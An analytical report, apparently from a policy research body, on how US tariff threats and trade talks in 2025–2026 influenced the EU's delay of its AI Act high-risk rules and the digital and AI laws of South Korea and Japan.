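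### The Supreme Court ruling and the turn to Section 301

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The ruling removed the administration's most flexible tariff power and struck down Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, including the one on European goods that the Turnberry agreement had set. The steel and aluminium tariffs survived because they rested on a different law, so Lutnick's offer still stood.

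Greer announced the replacement the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Supreme Court IEEPA Decision* (2026). He said the United States would immediately impose a temporary 10% surcharge on imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows such a charge for 150 days. It would then open a series of Section 301 investigations covering most large trading partners. The subjects he listed did not include AI safety rules, but they ranged from factory overcapacity to seafood and rice and included digital services taxes and "discrimination against U.S. technology companies and digital goods and services".

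The change made American tariff threats slower to carry out but probably more durable. Under the emergency law, Trump had been able to announce a tariff in a social media post and change it the next week. A Section 301 tariff requires an investigation and a formal finding, so the argument over whether the DMA discriminates would matter legally as well as politically. The tariff would also target one named practice, so the foreign government would know what it had to change to get the tariff lifted.

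Jennifer Thornton, the top lawyer in Greer's office, said "the goal is not revenue generation but really leverage". But Trump said the investigations would put "fair tariffs, or tariffs period, on other countries", and ITIF thinks the first cases were mainly a way to rebuild the tariffs that the court had struck down.

Those first cases support ITIF's reading. On 11 March, USTR (2026) opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in sixteen economies, including the EU. A second investigation covered forced labour in some sixty countries. Neither dealt with digital rules. In early June, ITIF was still arguing that the US should open a case on the DMA if talks failed.

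Greer had plenty of encouragement to start a case. At a congressional hearing on 16 April, the Republican representative Ben Cline asked what he would do about a list of European measures that included the DMA, digital services taxes and the EU Space Act. Cline also mentioned the Cloud and AI Development Act, a planned law on European computing capacity and public purchasing, but not the AI Act. Greer answered partly by asking for staff, because each new case needed a policy official, one or two lawyers and a political appointee. He may also have preferred to keep a case as a threat while he was in talks with the Commission.

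Two days before the Supreme Court ruled, Rubio signed a cable with instructions for American diplomats to oppose foreign laws that require companies to keep data within a country or restrict its transfer abroad. According to CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026), the State Department warned that such laws would "limit Artificial Intelligence (AI) and cloud services", and it cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as unnecessarily burdensome. This complaint was more closely related to AI than most of the trade threats were, but it concerned AI companies' access to data and customers, not how they test their models.

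### The talks of spring 2026

In March 2026 Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, urged European policymakers to reopen discussions on non-tariff barriers, which the law firm Steptoe takes to mean the DMA and DSA. The European Parliament was then considering the tariff cuts that the EU had promised at Turnberry. It attached conditions, later softened, under which the cuts would expire in December 2029 and the EU could suspend them if the United States had not met its commitments by the end of 2026.

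On 1 April the Commission confirmed that it was discussing a "dialogue" with Washington on digital technologies and markets but insisted that it would make no concessions on its rules, according to The Star's *EU, US to tackle digital frictions through talks* (2026). Greer said that after years of stonewalling, the two sides were discussing the DMA "really, for the first time ever". Šefčovič said at the end of April: "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk." Euronews, which quoted him, noted that Washington still made looser digital rules a condition for lower metal tariffs.

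The talks had produced no formal result by May. In its first formal review of the DMA, published on 28 April, the Commission called the law "fit for purpose" and proposed no changes. The worry in Brussels was that the Commission would relax enforcement, which it can do without asking the Parliament or admitting it. *Europe’s digital laws are not bargaining chips* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, warned that the dialogue could become a back door for weakening the laws. EDRi included the AI Act among the laws it wanted to protect, although the American side was talking about the DMA.

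Küsters tried to measure whether enforcement had already slackened. He used a university database of official DMA documents to compare the roughly sixteen months after Trump's inauguration with the ten and a half months before it, which began when the main duties took effect in March 2024. The total number of documents rose from 3.44 to 4.05 a month, but formal enforcement decisions fell 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month.

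The drop is less impressive in absolute numbers. The monthly rates imply about fourteen decisions in each period, although the second period was 50% longer. The first period also began with the Commission opening five investigations at once. Küsters himself says that the pattern does not prove political interference and could reflect a maturing law or a shortage of staff. The April 2025 fines also came after the inauguration.

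The Open Markets Institute's *Von der Leyen's DMA policy jeopardizes Europe's sovereignty* cites several media reports that von der Leyen personally stopped a DMA fine of more than a billion euros on Google while the case was still open, apparently to avoid American retaliation. The institute campaigns against large technology companies, and the reports relied on accounts from inside the Commission that outsiders cannot check. The reports resemble the earlier story about Apple, which was also fined in the end. The Commission announced a fine of nearly $1 billion on Google in July 2026, so if von der Leyen did hold back a penalty that spring, American pressure delayed the fine by some months and perhaps reduced it.

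Postponing a fine to manage trade relations would be legally doubtful. Küsters argues that the Commission may decide which cases to take first, but may not leave a confirmed violation unpunished for that reason. Proving in court that it had done so would be very hard. He adds that the AI Act has the same weakness, because the AI Office is part of the Commission and answers to the same political leadership. If Washington could persuade that leadership to enforce the Act gently, it would not need to get the Act amended. The AI Office's power to fine model makers was due to begin in August 2026.

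## The EU's delay of its high-risk AI rules

In July 2025 the Commission refused to "stop the clock" on the AI Act, but on 19 November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. (An omnibus is a single EU bill that amends several laws.) The amendments took effect in July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. Most of the evidence points to causes inside Europe, although press reports attributed the delay partly to American pressure.

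### What the amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved some dates and left others alone.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the annex, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
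| Duties of general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay will have effects after 2027. A company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems launched during the extra sixteen months can therefore avoid the rules too, possibly for years.

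Some requirements also became looser. AI that only makes a regulated product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component. The AI Act no longer applies directly to industrial machinery, and the Commission must write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to support that understanding.

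Other changes made the Act stricter. After a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI, lawmakers banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent. They also gave the AI Office sole charge of AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, and of most AI systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, including many of the best-known chatbots. For these systems, it can inspect a company's premises, demand access to the technology and impose daily penalties.

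Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the EU did not pause the duties of general-purpose model makers. These duties fall mostly on American laboratories.

### From proposal to law

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the high-risk rules for the uses in the annex would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and those for regulated products twelve months after. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the Parliament both made these the fixed starting dates. Members of the Parliament wanted predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) adds that lawmakers were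 reluctant to let the Commission decide when such important duties would start.

Lawmakers also reversed two of the Commission's proposals. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system in an EU database if they had judged it low-risk despite its use in a high-risk area. Lawmakers kept the requirement but shortened the form. They also insisted that companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias only when strictly necessary. The EU's data protection authorities had objected to both proposals in January 2026.

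The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45. Both already agreed on the delay, but talks between them broke down in the early hours of 29 April, after twelve hours. Bracy reported in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that they had disagreed about the Act's overlap with laws on particular products.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Much of the new reluctance came from French members. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that most French members of the centrist and socialist groups abstained, and that the nationalist Patriots for Europe refused to support the compromise. The Council adopted the law on 29 June (Council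 of the European Union, *Voting result*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July.

### Late technical standards

The EU's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The AI Act states its requirements broadly, for example that a high-risk system must be accurate and that its maker must manage its risks. Technical standards turn these requirements into specific tests and procedures, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Many national authorities were also not yet in place. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs more than was justified.

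European politicians had argued this well before November. On 6 June 2025 Poland, which then chaired the Council, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU should not rule out a postponement if the standards were not ready. Later that month Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to take effect "without there being common standards", VinciWorks' *Growing pressure to delay EU AI Act as member states speak out* reported. In September Virkkunen opposed a delay but stressed that standards and national authorities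 had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

Late standards explain very well which rules the EU postponed. It delayed the duties of high-risk system makers, who had no finished standards to follow, but let those of model makers, who had a finished Code of Practice, begin on time. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have had more reason to postpone the model makers' duties.

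The missing standards are a weaker explanation for the rest of the package. The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on them. The final dates do not depend on them either, so the high-risk rules could begin in December 2027 with some standards still unfinished.

Governments were also partly responsible for their own delays. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warned of a "vicious circle" in which talk of a pause encourages governments to put off appointing their authorities, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, favoured a pause anyway.

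### Competitiveness after the Draghi report

In a September 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed Europe's weak competitiveness partly on excessive regulation. On 8 November EU leaders met in Budapest and called for a "simplification revolution". Trump had been elected three days earlier but would not take office until January, so the leaders were not responding to demands from his administration.

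From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten simplification packages, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The AI amendments were part of the seventh package. A programme this wide is hard to attribute to an American complaint about technology rules.

Draghi (2025) also called for a delay in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, a speech of 16 September. He said the Act's bans had caused no major trouble and the Code had clarified companies' responsibilities, but he wanted the EU to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". The Commission's proposal two months later made the same distinction, delaying the high-risk rules but not those for model makers.

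On 18 November the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that France and Germany both supported a one-year delay (Brandstätter 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). She argued that companies needed time to adapt and should not face legal uncertainty in the meantime (CADE, *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*). She was speaking at a Berlin summit on European digital sovereignty, where Macron warned that Europe must not become a "vassal" in the rivalry between the United States and China. At least in public, then, the two governments supported lighter rules as a way to depend less on American technology.

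Draghi pointed out that American developers had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year and European developers only three. But postponing the high-risk rules does little to help European companies train such models, because the rules govern particular uses of AI.

The expected savings were also small. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a research briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), cites the Commission's estimate that its amendments would save up to €429.5 million a year, or about one euro per EU resident. More than half of that would have come from removing the duty to train staff, which lawmakers later softened instead of removing.

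Worry about competitiveness explains why European leaders were looking for rules to relax. The approaching deadline and the unfinished standards better explain why the Commission resisted until November 2025, more than a year after Draghi's report.

### Company lobbying

American business groups wanted a delay. On the day Poland made its proposal, Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce strongly supported it and called the AI Act "not ready". CCIA Europe, a lobby for technology companies, asked for a temporary suspension (Stieffatre, *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). CCIA later asked lawmakers to fix the dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and they did.

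Companies also had good access to the Commission. It held five "reality check" meetings to hear how businesses were coping with the rules, and industry representatives made up a large majority of attendees, according to Fudan University. IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* reported that at a hearing in January 2026, members of the European Parliament questioned the influence of large American companies. When negotiators reached their deal in May, critics told Reuters (2026) that Europe was caving in to Big Tech.

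But European companies also lobbied for a delay. Euronews reported that the chief executives of Siemens, Philips, ASML and Mistral were among those who asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. In March 2026 several business groups asked lawmakers to regulate AI in products through each sector's own safety law, and the machinery industry got roughly this. European firms hold more than half the world market in industrial automation, according to Draghi's figures, so the machinery change, the most substantial loosening in the final law, probably helped European manufacturers more than Silicon Valley companies.

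Companies lost on several points too. The chief executives had asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, and the EU refused.

Lobbying may have helped to secure the delay and shape its details, but companies did not control the result. One example is the requirement to mark AI-generated content, which matters greatly to the makers of chatbots and image generators. According to The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), an early draft gave systems already on the market an extra year to comply. The Commission's final proposal gave them six months. CCIA asked lawmakers to restore the full year, but they allowed only four months.

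### American pressure

The main evidence of American influence is a Financial Times report, carried by The Irish Times, in which a senior EU official said that Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to its digital rules, including the AI Act. The EU had agreed to its trade deal that summer partly because it feared Trump would cut off weapons or intelligence for Ukraine, and officials were still wary of provoking him.

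The timing is also consistent with American influence. The United States had asked for a pause in the Act in its letter of April 2025, and in August Trump had threatened tariffs over digital rules. In September the Commission still rejected a general pause, and Euronews reported fears that it might give in to American pressure. On 30 September Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, opposed "stopping the clock", according to CADE's *European competition chief says she does not support 'stop-the-clock' moves*. Seven weeks later the Commission proposed the delay. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* named the United States among those that had pushed for it.

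But "engaging" could mean that American officials negotiated over the text, or only that the Commission kept them informed. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 7 November that it was hearing concerns "from the industry and from our member states", according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025). He added that such decisions were not for a third country to make, but he would probably have said this whether the Americans had negotiated or only been kept informed.

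The content of the law is more informative, and it does not look much like a concession to Trump. The April letter was mainly about the Code and the duties of model makers, and the EU left those duties in force. Lawmakers also gave the AI Office more power over companies that are mostly American, and responded to a scandal at one of them with a new ban. Still, those companies may prefer one regulator to many national ones, and Washington may find a single regulator easier to lobby. American companies that sell hiring or credit software also gained from the delay, so Washington had some reason to welcome it.

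The Commission would probably have proposed some delay even under a friendlier American president. The high-risk rules were due to apply in less than nine months, no standards were finished, and several member governments had asked for a delay. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to agree and less willing to look for alternatives, but the final text can be explained without it.

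### The platform laws as a check

Washington pressed the EU hardest on its two platform laws, the DSA and the DMA, with tariff threats, visa bans and the offer of cheaper steel exports. The EU amended neither, although those two laws should have changed first if American pressure were the main force behind changes in EU law. The 2026 regulation changed the AI Act and the laws on civil aviation and machinery. The Commission's wider proposals on data, privacy and cybersecurity were still going through the legislature that summer, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and they would not change the platforms' main duties either.

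Poland had suggested pausing the Digital Services Act, as well as the AI Act, wherever technical standards were incomplete, according to CADE's *EU tech chief Virkkunen opens door to AI act implementation delays*. This gave the Commission a European reason to pause the Digital Services Act, but it did not take up the idea. In the same week as its AI proposal, the Commission began to investigate whether the Digital Markets Act should cover the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, concluded from such events that the package owed more to "home-grown fears" about innovation than to the Trump administration.

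The comparison shows that American pressure was not enough by itself to change an EU law, though it may have played a smaller role. The high-risk rules may have been the easiest concession, since European governments and companies already wanted a delay. Foreign pressure may work best when politicians at home want the same thing.

The proposed changes to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, may also reflect US pressure. They would let AI developers use personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", without asking each person for consent. Vance had attacked the GDPR in Paris, and Allison and Rugova, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the changes would give American laboratories a great deal of European data. But Draghi had also asked for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR.

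### Was the delay a mistake?

Some critics thought that relaxing the rules would encourage Washington to ask for more. *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), notes that within days of the proposal, Commerce Secretary Lutnick demanded changes to the DMA and DSA. It compares this with the American demands that continued after the Turnberry agreement. It also argues that the Commission had accepted Washington's central accusation, that Europe lags because it regulates too much.

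Lutnick's demand is weak evidence that the package encouraged him, because American officials had been complaining about both platform laws since February. The point about the accusation is more persuasive, because once the Commission had called its own rules a burden on innovation, it could less easily tell the Americans that similar complaints about the DMA were unfounded.

The delay can be defended as sound administration because a company should be able to find out what a law requires before a regulator can fine it. Without standards, a large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out the requirements, while a small one may have to guess or stay out of the market. The delay also left the main requirements for most high-risk systems unchanged. If the EU had started the rules on time but enforced them leniently, companies would have faced more uncertainty and the Commission would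 have had more room for favouritism.

The delay makes people rejected for a job or loan wait sixteen months longer for the protections in the high-risk rules. According to Niestadt, small businesses that answered the Commission's consultation had asked for more guidance and support tools rather than legal changes.

The Commission also did not publish an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no alternatives it could usefully compare. That is unconvincing, since lawmakers soon chose between flexible and fixed dates and rejected some of the other changes. A shorter delay with a firm deadline for the standards was another option. The Commission had reasonable grounds for a postponement, but it did little to show that this one was the right length or that the unrelated changes belonged with it.

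### The debate over the Brussels effect

The delay also revived a debate about how far EU law shapes rules elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this influence the "Brussels effect". Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because running separate versions of a product costs more, and other governments may copy the laws. Bradford said that the EU's package, whatever people called it, was "moving away from the high water mark of regulation".

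Allison and Rugova saw a "Washington Pull" towards looser American rules, but they left open whether Europe was giving way to American pressure or to its own economic worries. ECFR's commentary argues that the EU damages its influence when it adopts the language of large technology companies, because other countries admired EU rules for putting rights ahead of commercial interests. Fudan University's analysts were less pessimistic, noting that lawmakers had kept the thresholds for sensitive data and added a ban. They described the revision as a change to the pace and paperwork of the rules rather than their direction.

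None of these writers names a country that dropped or weakened a law because of the EU's delay, so the lost influence is still mostly a prediction. The prediction is most plausible for the high-risk rules, because until December 2027 foreign legislators can't see how those rules work in practice, and companies have less reason to build compliance systems that they might later use worldwide. By contrast, the duties to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft also benefit people outside Europe, because a developer normally trains one model for many markets.

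## South Korea, Japan and Australia in trade talks with Washington

South Korea, Japan and Australia all rely on American forces for their defence, and each has a much smaller market than the EU, so they were likely candidates if Washington could make any ally give up its AI rules. By the start of 2026 all three had lighter AI rules than the EU. But South Korea and Japan had settled the main design of their AI laws before Vance spoke in Paris, and American negotiators spent most of their effort on platforms, data and government purchasing.

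### The annual barrier reports

Every spring the US Trade Representative (USTR) sends Congress the National Trade Estimate report, a list of foreign measures that hinder American exports. The report has no legal force, but it can supply evidence for a Section 301 case. USTR prepares it with other agencies and American embassies and asks the public for comments (USTR 2026). An entry may therefore reflect either a government priority or one company's grievance. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, made the same point, according to *Washington also targets Korea’s Online Platform Act and other non-tariff barriers*, SemiWiki's repost of a BusinessKorea article.

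AI laws have been a small part of these reports. The American consumer group Public Citizen says in its *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* that the 2025 edition listed some, including the EU's. In October 2025 CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked USTR to cover "potential challenges to the development of AI" in the next edition, along with platform regulation, limits on cloud services and several other subjects (CCIA, 2025).

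When the 2026 edition came out on 31 March, CCIA (2026) welcomed its attention to digital services taxes, platform regulation, data localisation, content quotas and forced payments for news, but did not mention AI laws. The report's country chapters may still include criticism of some AI laws, but CCIA had asked for AI entries and would probably have mentioned any prominent ones.

Greer's priorities looked similar in April 2026. He testified to the House Ways and Means Committee that his office had "certain Section 301 potential actions in draft" and wanted "outcomes" on digital regulation from the EU, Australia and South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU*. His example of a good outcome was France's decision not to raise its digital services tax to 6%. In the reported remarks, he mentioned neither Japan nor any AI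 law. USTR's public list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, includes no investigation of digital rules in South Korea, Japan or Australia.

### South Korea

Washington's main requests to Seoul are in the trade deal that Trump and President Lee Jae Myung completed in November 2025. South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and most of its exports would face a 15% tariff instead of 25%. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the two governments commit to ensure that Korean digital laws, "including network usage fees and online platform regulations", do not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. They also promise to make it easier to send location, reinsurance and personal data abroad. Seoul had defence interests at stake as well as tariffs, since the same document includes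 American support for Korean nuclear-powered submarines.

Seoul accepted more specific wording than the EU had at Turnberry, where the joint statement did not name platform rules. USTR's summary of the terms, *The United States and Korea Agree to the Korea Strategic Trade*, adds a Korean promise to make procedure in competition cases fairer, such as by protecting the confidentiality of lawyers' advice, but contains no clause on AI.

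In a separate memorandum from late October, called the Technology Prosperity Deal like the British one, the United States and South Korea said they would pursue "pro-innovation" AI policies, promote exports of AI hardware and software, reduce burdens on technology companies and digital platforms, and have their AI institutes work together. The law firm Mintz (2025) described that month's arrangements with South Korea and Japan as cooperation on AI exports and supply chains, and noted that many of the agreements Trump announced on the trip were not binding. The memorandum favours light AI rules in general terms but contains no request that South Korea change its AI law.

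That law, the AI Basic Act, dates from December 2024, when Biden was still president. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the AI industry, but it also imposes duties, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* summarises for American exporters:

- Companies that offer generative or "high-impact" AI must tell users in advance that they are dealing with AI. They may also have to label the output, especially realistic images, video and audio.
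- Companies with high-impact AI, roughly the counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems, must manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.
- Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks. The rules look for models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, use state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights.
- Large foreign companies with no Korean office must appoint a local representative. One million average daily users in South Korea is enough to trigger this duty.

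South Korea's computing threshold is ten times the EU's and equals the one in Biden's revoked order. In January 2026 CCIA (2026) still complained to USTR about "discriminatory computational thresholds in South Korea". The familiar argument is that a rule based on size mostly affects American companies. By contrast, the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, called the Act flexible and less prescriptive than the EU's law, and advised American companies on how to comply. Its guide is commercial advice rather than trade policy, but it does not read like a complaint about a trade barrier.

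South Korea's science ministry, which enforces the AI Basic Act, is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) attributes the decision to pressure from Korean businesses and delays to the EU's law. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they did not feel ready to comply, and at least one member of parliament had proposed waiting until 2029. The ministry raised the idea of a grace period in September 2025 and set the one-year minimum on 12 November, the same week as the joint fact sheet with Washington. The published trade terms do not mention the Act, and the Korean reasons are enough to explain the grace period, although its timing might suggest a concession.

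South Korea copied the European idea of giving companies more time, although its own AI rules took effect on schedule. The European delay therefore had at least some influence abroad, as writers worried about the Brussels effect had predicted.

The grace period also weakens the Act less than it might seem to, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with €35 million or more in the EU. The Korean fine would hardly affect a large developer even after the grace period ends. Companies that care about their reputation or their relations with the ministry already have other reasons to comply.

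Parliament has continued to revise the Act. Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 directed public bodies to consider AI products first and added support for people who have difficulty using AI, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026) reports that members introduced nine more amendment bills between late June and early August. One would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies limit in advance what an AI agent may do. A third would exempt simple edits, such as colour correction, from labelling. Parliament does not appear to be retreating from AI safety under foreign pressure, though most such bills never become law.

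In October 2026 Amazon's cloud business called South Korea's AI Basic Act a useful reference for other countries because it had emphasised guidance over punishment in its first year, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*.

#### Platform bills, maps and chips

American pressure had more visible effects on other digital rules. Lee's Democratic Party wanted new laws to restrain dominant online platforms and protect the merchants who sell through them. ITIF (2025) reported approvingly that Representative Carol Miller had reintroduced a bill that would authorise trade restrictions if South Korea passed discriminatory platform rules. The US government also criticised the proposals in its 2026 barrier report, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier*.

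The Korean bills stalled. Ju Biung-ghi, who now heads the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), the competition regulator, said at his confirmation hearing in September 2025 that the trade talks made it hard to press ahead with the law on platform monopolies. His statement is unusually direct evidence that American pressure delayed a law, because he would have been the official enforcing it. Domestic opposition was also an obstacle. The previous government had retreated from a similar law in 2024 after Korean technology companies and the US Chamber of Commerce objected.

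South Korea also made a concession on maps. For years it had refused to let Google export detailed map data, mainly for security reasons, which limited Google Maps' service there. The government approved the export with conditions on 27 February 2026, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Q1 2026 U.S.-Korea Trade, Investment, and Diplomacy Ledger*. The trade deal had specifically mentioned location data, so American pressure was a likely cause.

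The new AI entry in the 2026 barrier report was about government purchasing. In May 2025, South Korea's science ministry accepted bids only from Korean companies when it bought advanced AI chips and cloud services. USTR said this shut out American cloud providers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*. USTR also objected to security rules for public cloud contracts and to a requirement that government network equipment use Korean encryption methods.

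A ministry official replied that the tender had been an exception, because the money came from a supplementary budget and the country urgently needed its own models and computing power for national security. *What the US Overlooks While Criticizing Korea's Digital Barriers*, an opinion column in The Asia Business Daily, reports this reply and adds that the 2026 tender was open to foreign companies. South Korea may have relaxed the restriction because of American complaints or because the emergency programme had ended. In either case, the dispute was over who could sell AI equipment to the Korean government and did not concern how developers test their models.

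#### The Coupang petition

The most bitter dispute involved Coupang, an online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea but has an American parent company and shares that trade in New York. In November 2025 it disclosed a leak of personal data from about 33 million users, well over half of South Korea's population. Several Korean authorities opened investigations.

Greenoaks and Altimeter, two American investors in Coupang, responded on 22 January 2026 with a *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). They asked Washington to treat the Korean government's conduct towards the company as an unfair trade practice. If USTR had agreed, it could have imposed tariffs on Korean exporters unconnected to Coupang.

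The investors withdrew the petition in March, just as USTR's deadline to decide on an investigation arrived, which let Greer avoid both a formal dispute with Seoul and a public rejection of American investors. Greenoaks (2026) said the issue had already led to "meaningful engagement" between the two governments and that the administration was planning broader Section 301 actions. The Korean trade ministry denied on 9 March that USTR would investigate Korea's digital rules, and the cases USTR opened that week concerned factory capacity and forced labour.

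The complaint continued after the petition ended. On 1 July the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report accusing South Korea of "discriminatory attacks" on Coupang and other American firms (The Korea Times, *House committee issues report accusing Korea of 'discriminatory attacks' on Coupang*, 2026). The next day a White House official said President Lee's government had "singled out" the company (The Korea Times, *White House official says Coupang 'singled out' by Lee gov't*, 2026).

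Supporters of the American case can cite Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim (2026). *South Korea’s Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* found that the KFTC's average penalty on an American company from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times its average on a Korean one, or three times when cases about abuse of a dominant position are excluded. Those cases made up 87% of American penalties, so a few very large fines could explain much of the 21-fold difference. The American companies that regulators investigate in South Korea also tend to be big, and fines usually rise with the sales involved. The comparison would be stronger if it matched Korean and American firms of similar size that had broken the same rule.

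Coupang is a poor example of discrimination, because almost any government would investigate a leak on that scale. It is less clear whether Korea's other inquiries into the company, some of them about competition, would have gone as far without public anger over the leak.

Seoul tried to persuade Washington rather than give in. In July Yeo met Greer, ten members of Congress and companies including Google and Apple, and told the lawmakers and companies that Korean digital rules did not discriminate (송, 2026, *정부, 쿠팡 사태 美 우려 진화…미 정부·의회 설득 총력*). The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, said many American politicians wrongly saw Coupang as a major channel for selling American farm products in Korea. He expected any new Section 301 tariffs to stay within the agreed 15% (Lee, 2026, *US politicians misunderstand Coupang's role*).

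In September the Seoul High Court refused to suspend an order for a KFTC inspection that Coupang had resisted. Ju promised to review the agency's internal rules but said it would enforce Korean law regardless of a company's nationality, according to *Coupang dispute raises stakes in Korea's $350 bil. US investment talks* (Lee, 2026). A month later Tami Overby, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, warned that Washington saw Coupang as a test of how South Korea treats successful American firms and argued that investment alone would not settle the matter (Lee, 2026, *Coupang issue becomes bellwether for Korea's treatment of US firms*).

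Only one of the disputes with South Korea involved a law on AI itself.

| Dispute | Connection with AI | What South Korea did |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | A law on AI itself | Put it into force on time; deferred most fines |
| Chip and cloud tender | Purchase of AI equipment | Opened the 2026 tender to foreign companies |
| Platform bills | None directly | Had not passed them by October 2026 |
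| Map data | None directly | Approved Google's request with conditions |
| Coupang | None | Continued its investigations |

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, inside a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. The AI Basic Act then gave it a legal basis. The institute studies AI risks and works with foreign institutes, while the ministry enforces the Act. USTR's summary of the trade deal does not mention the institute, and the October memorandum treats it as a partner for its American counterpart.

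### Japan

The clearest American complaint against Japan concerned its smartphone law, the Mobile Software Competition Act, which makes Apple and Google allow rival app stores and other ways to pay for apps. This lets developers avoid commissions of 15% to 30%, according to CSIS's *Starting Up the Competition*. In an October 2025 letter, written just before Trump travelled to Tokyo, members of Congress praised his trade agreement with Japan but complained that the law drew on the EU's "highly problematic" Digital Markets Act (Office of Rep. Adrian Smith, 2025). Public Citizen also counted the law among the nine digital competition measures it found in one of the barrier reports.

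Japan's smartphone law took full effect on schedule on 18 December 2025. In July 2026 the competition authority published a second round of compliance reports from Apple and Google, according to MLex's *Japan publishes second Apple, Google smartphone-law compliance reports*. The American response may have been milder partly because the law lets the two companies keep some restrictions to protect security, privacy and children. Washington also had reason to protect its deal with Japan, which was promising to invest $550 billion in the United States.

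Japan did not need to soften its AI law, because the law has no fines, no list of high-risk uses and no duty to test a model before release. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, sets up a government headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and requires a national plan. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice.

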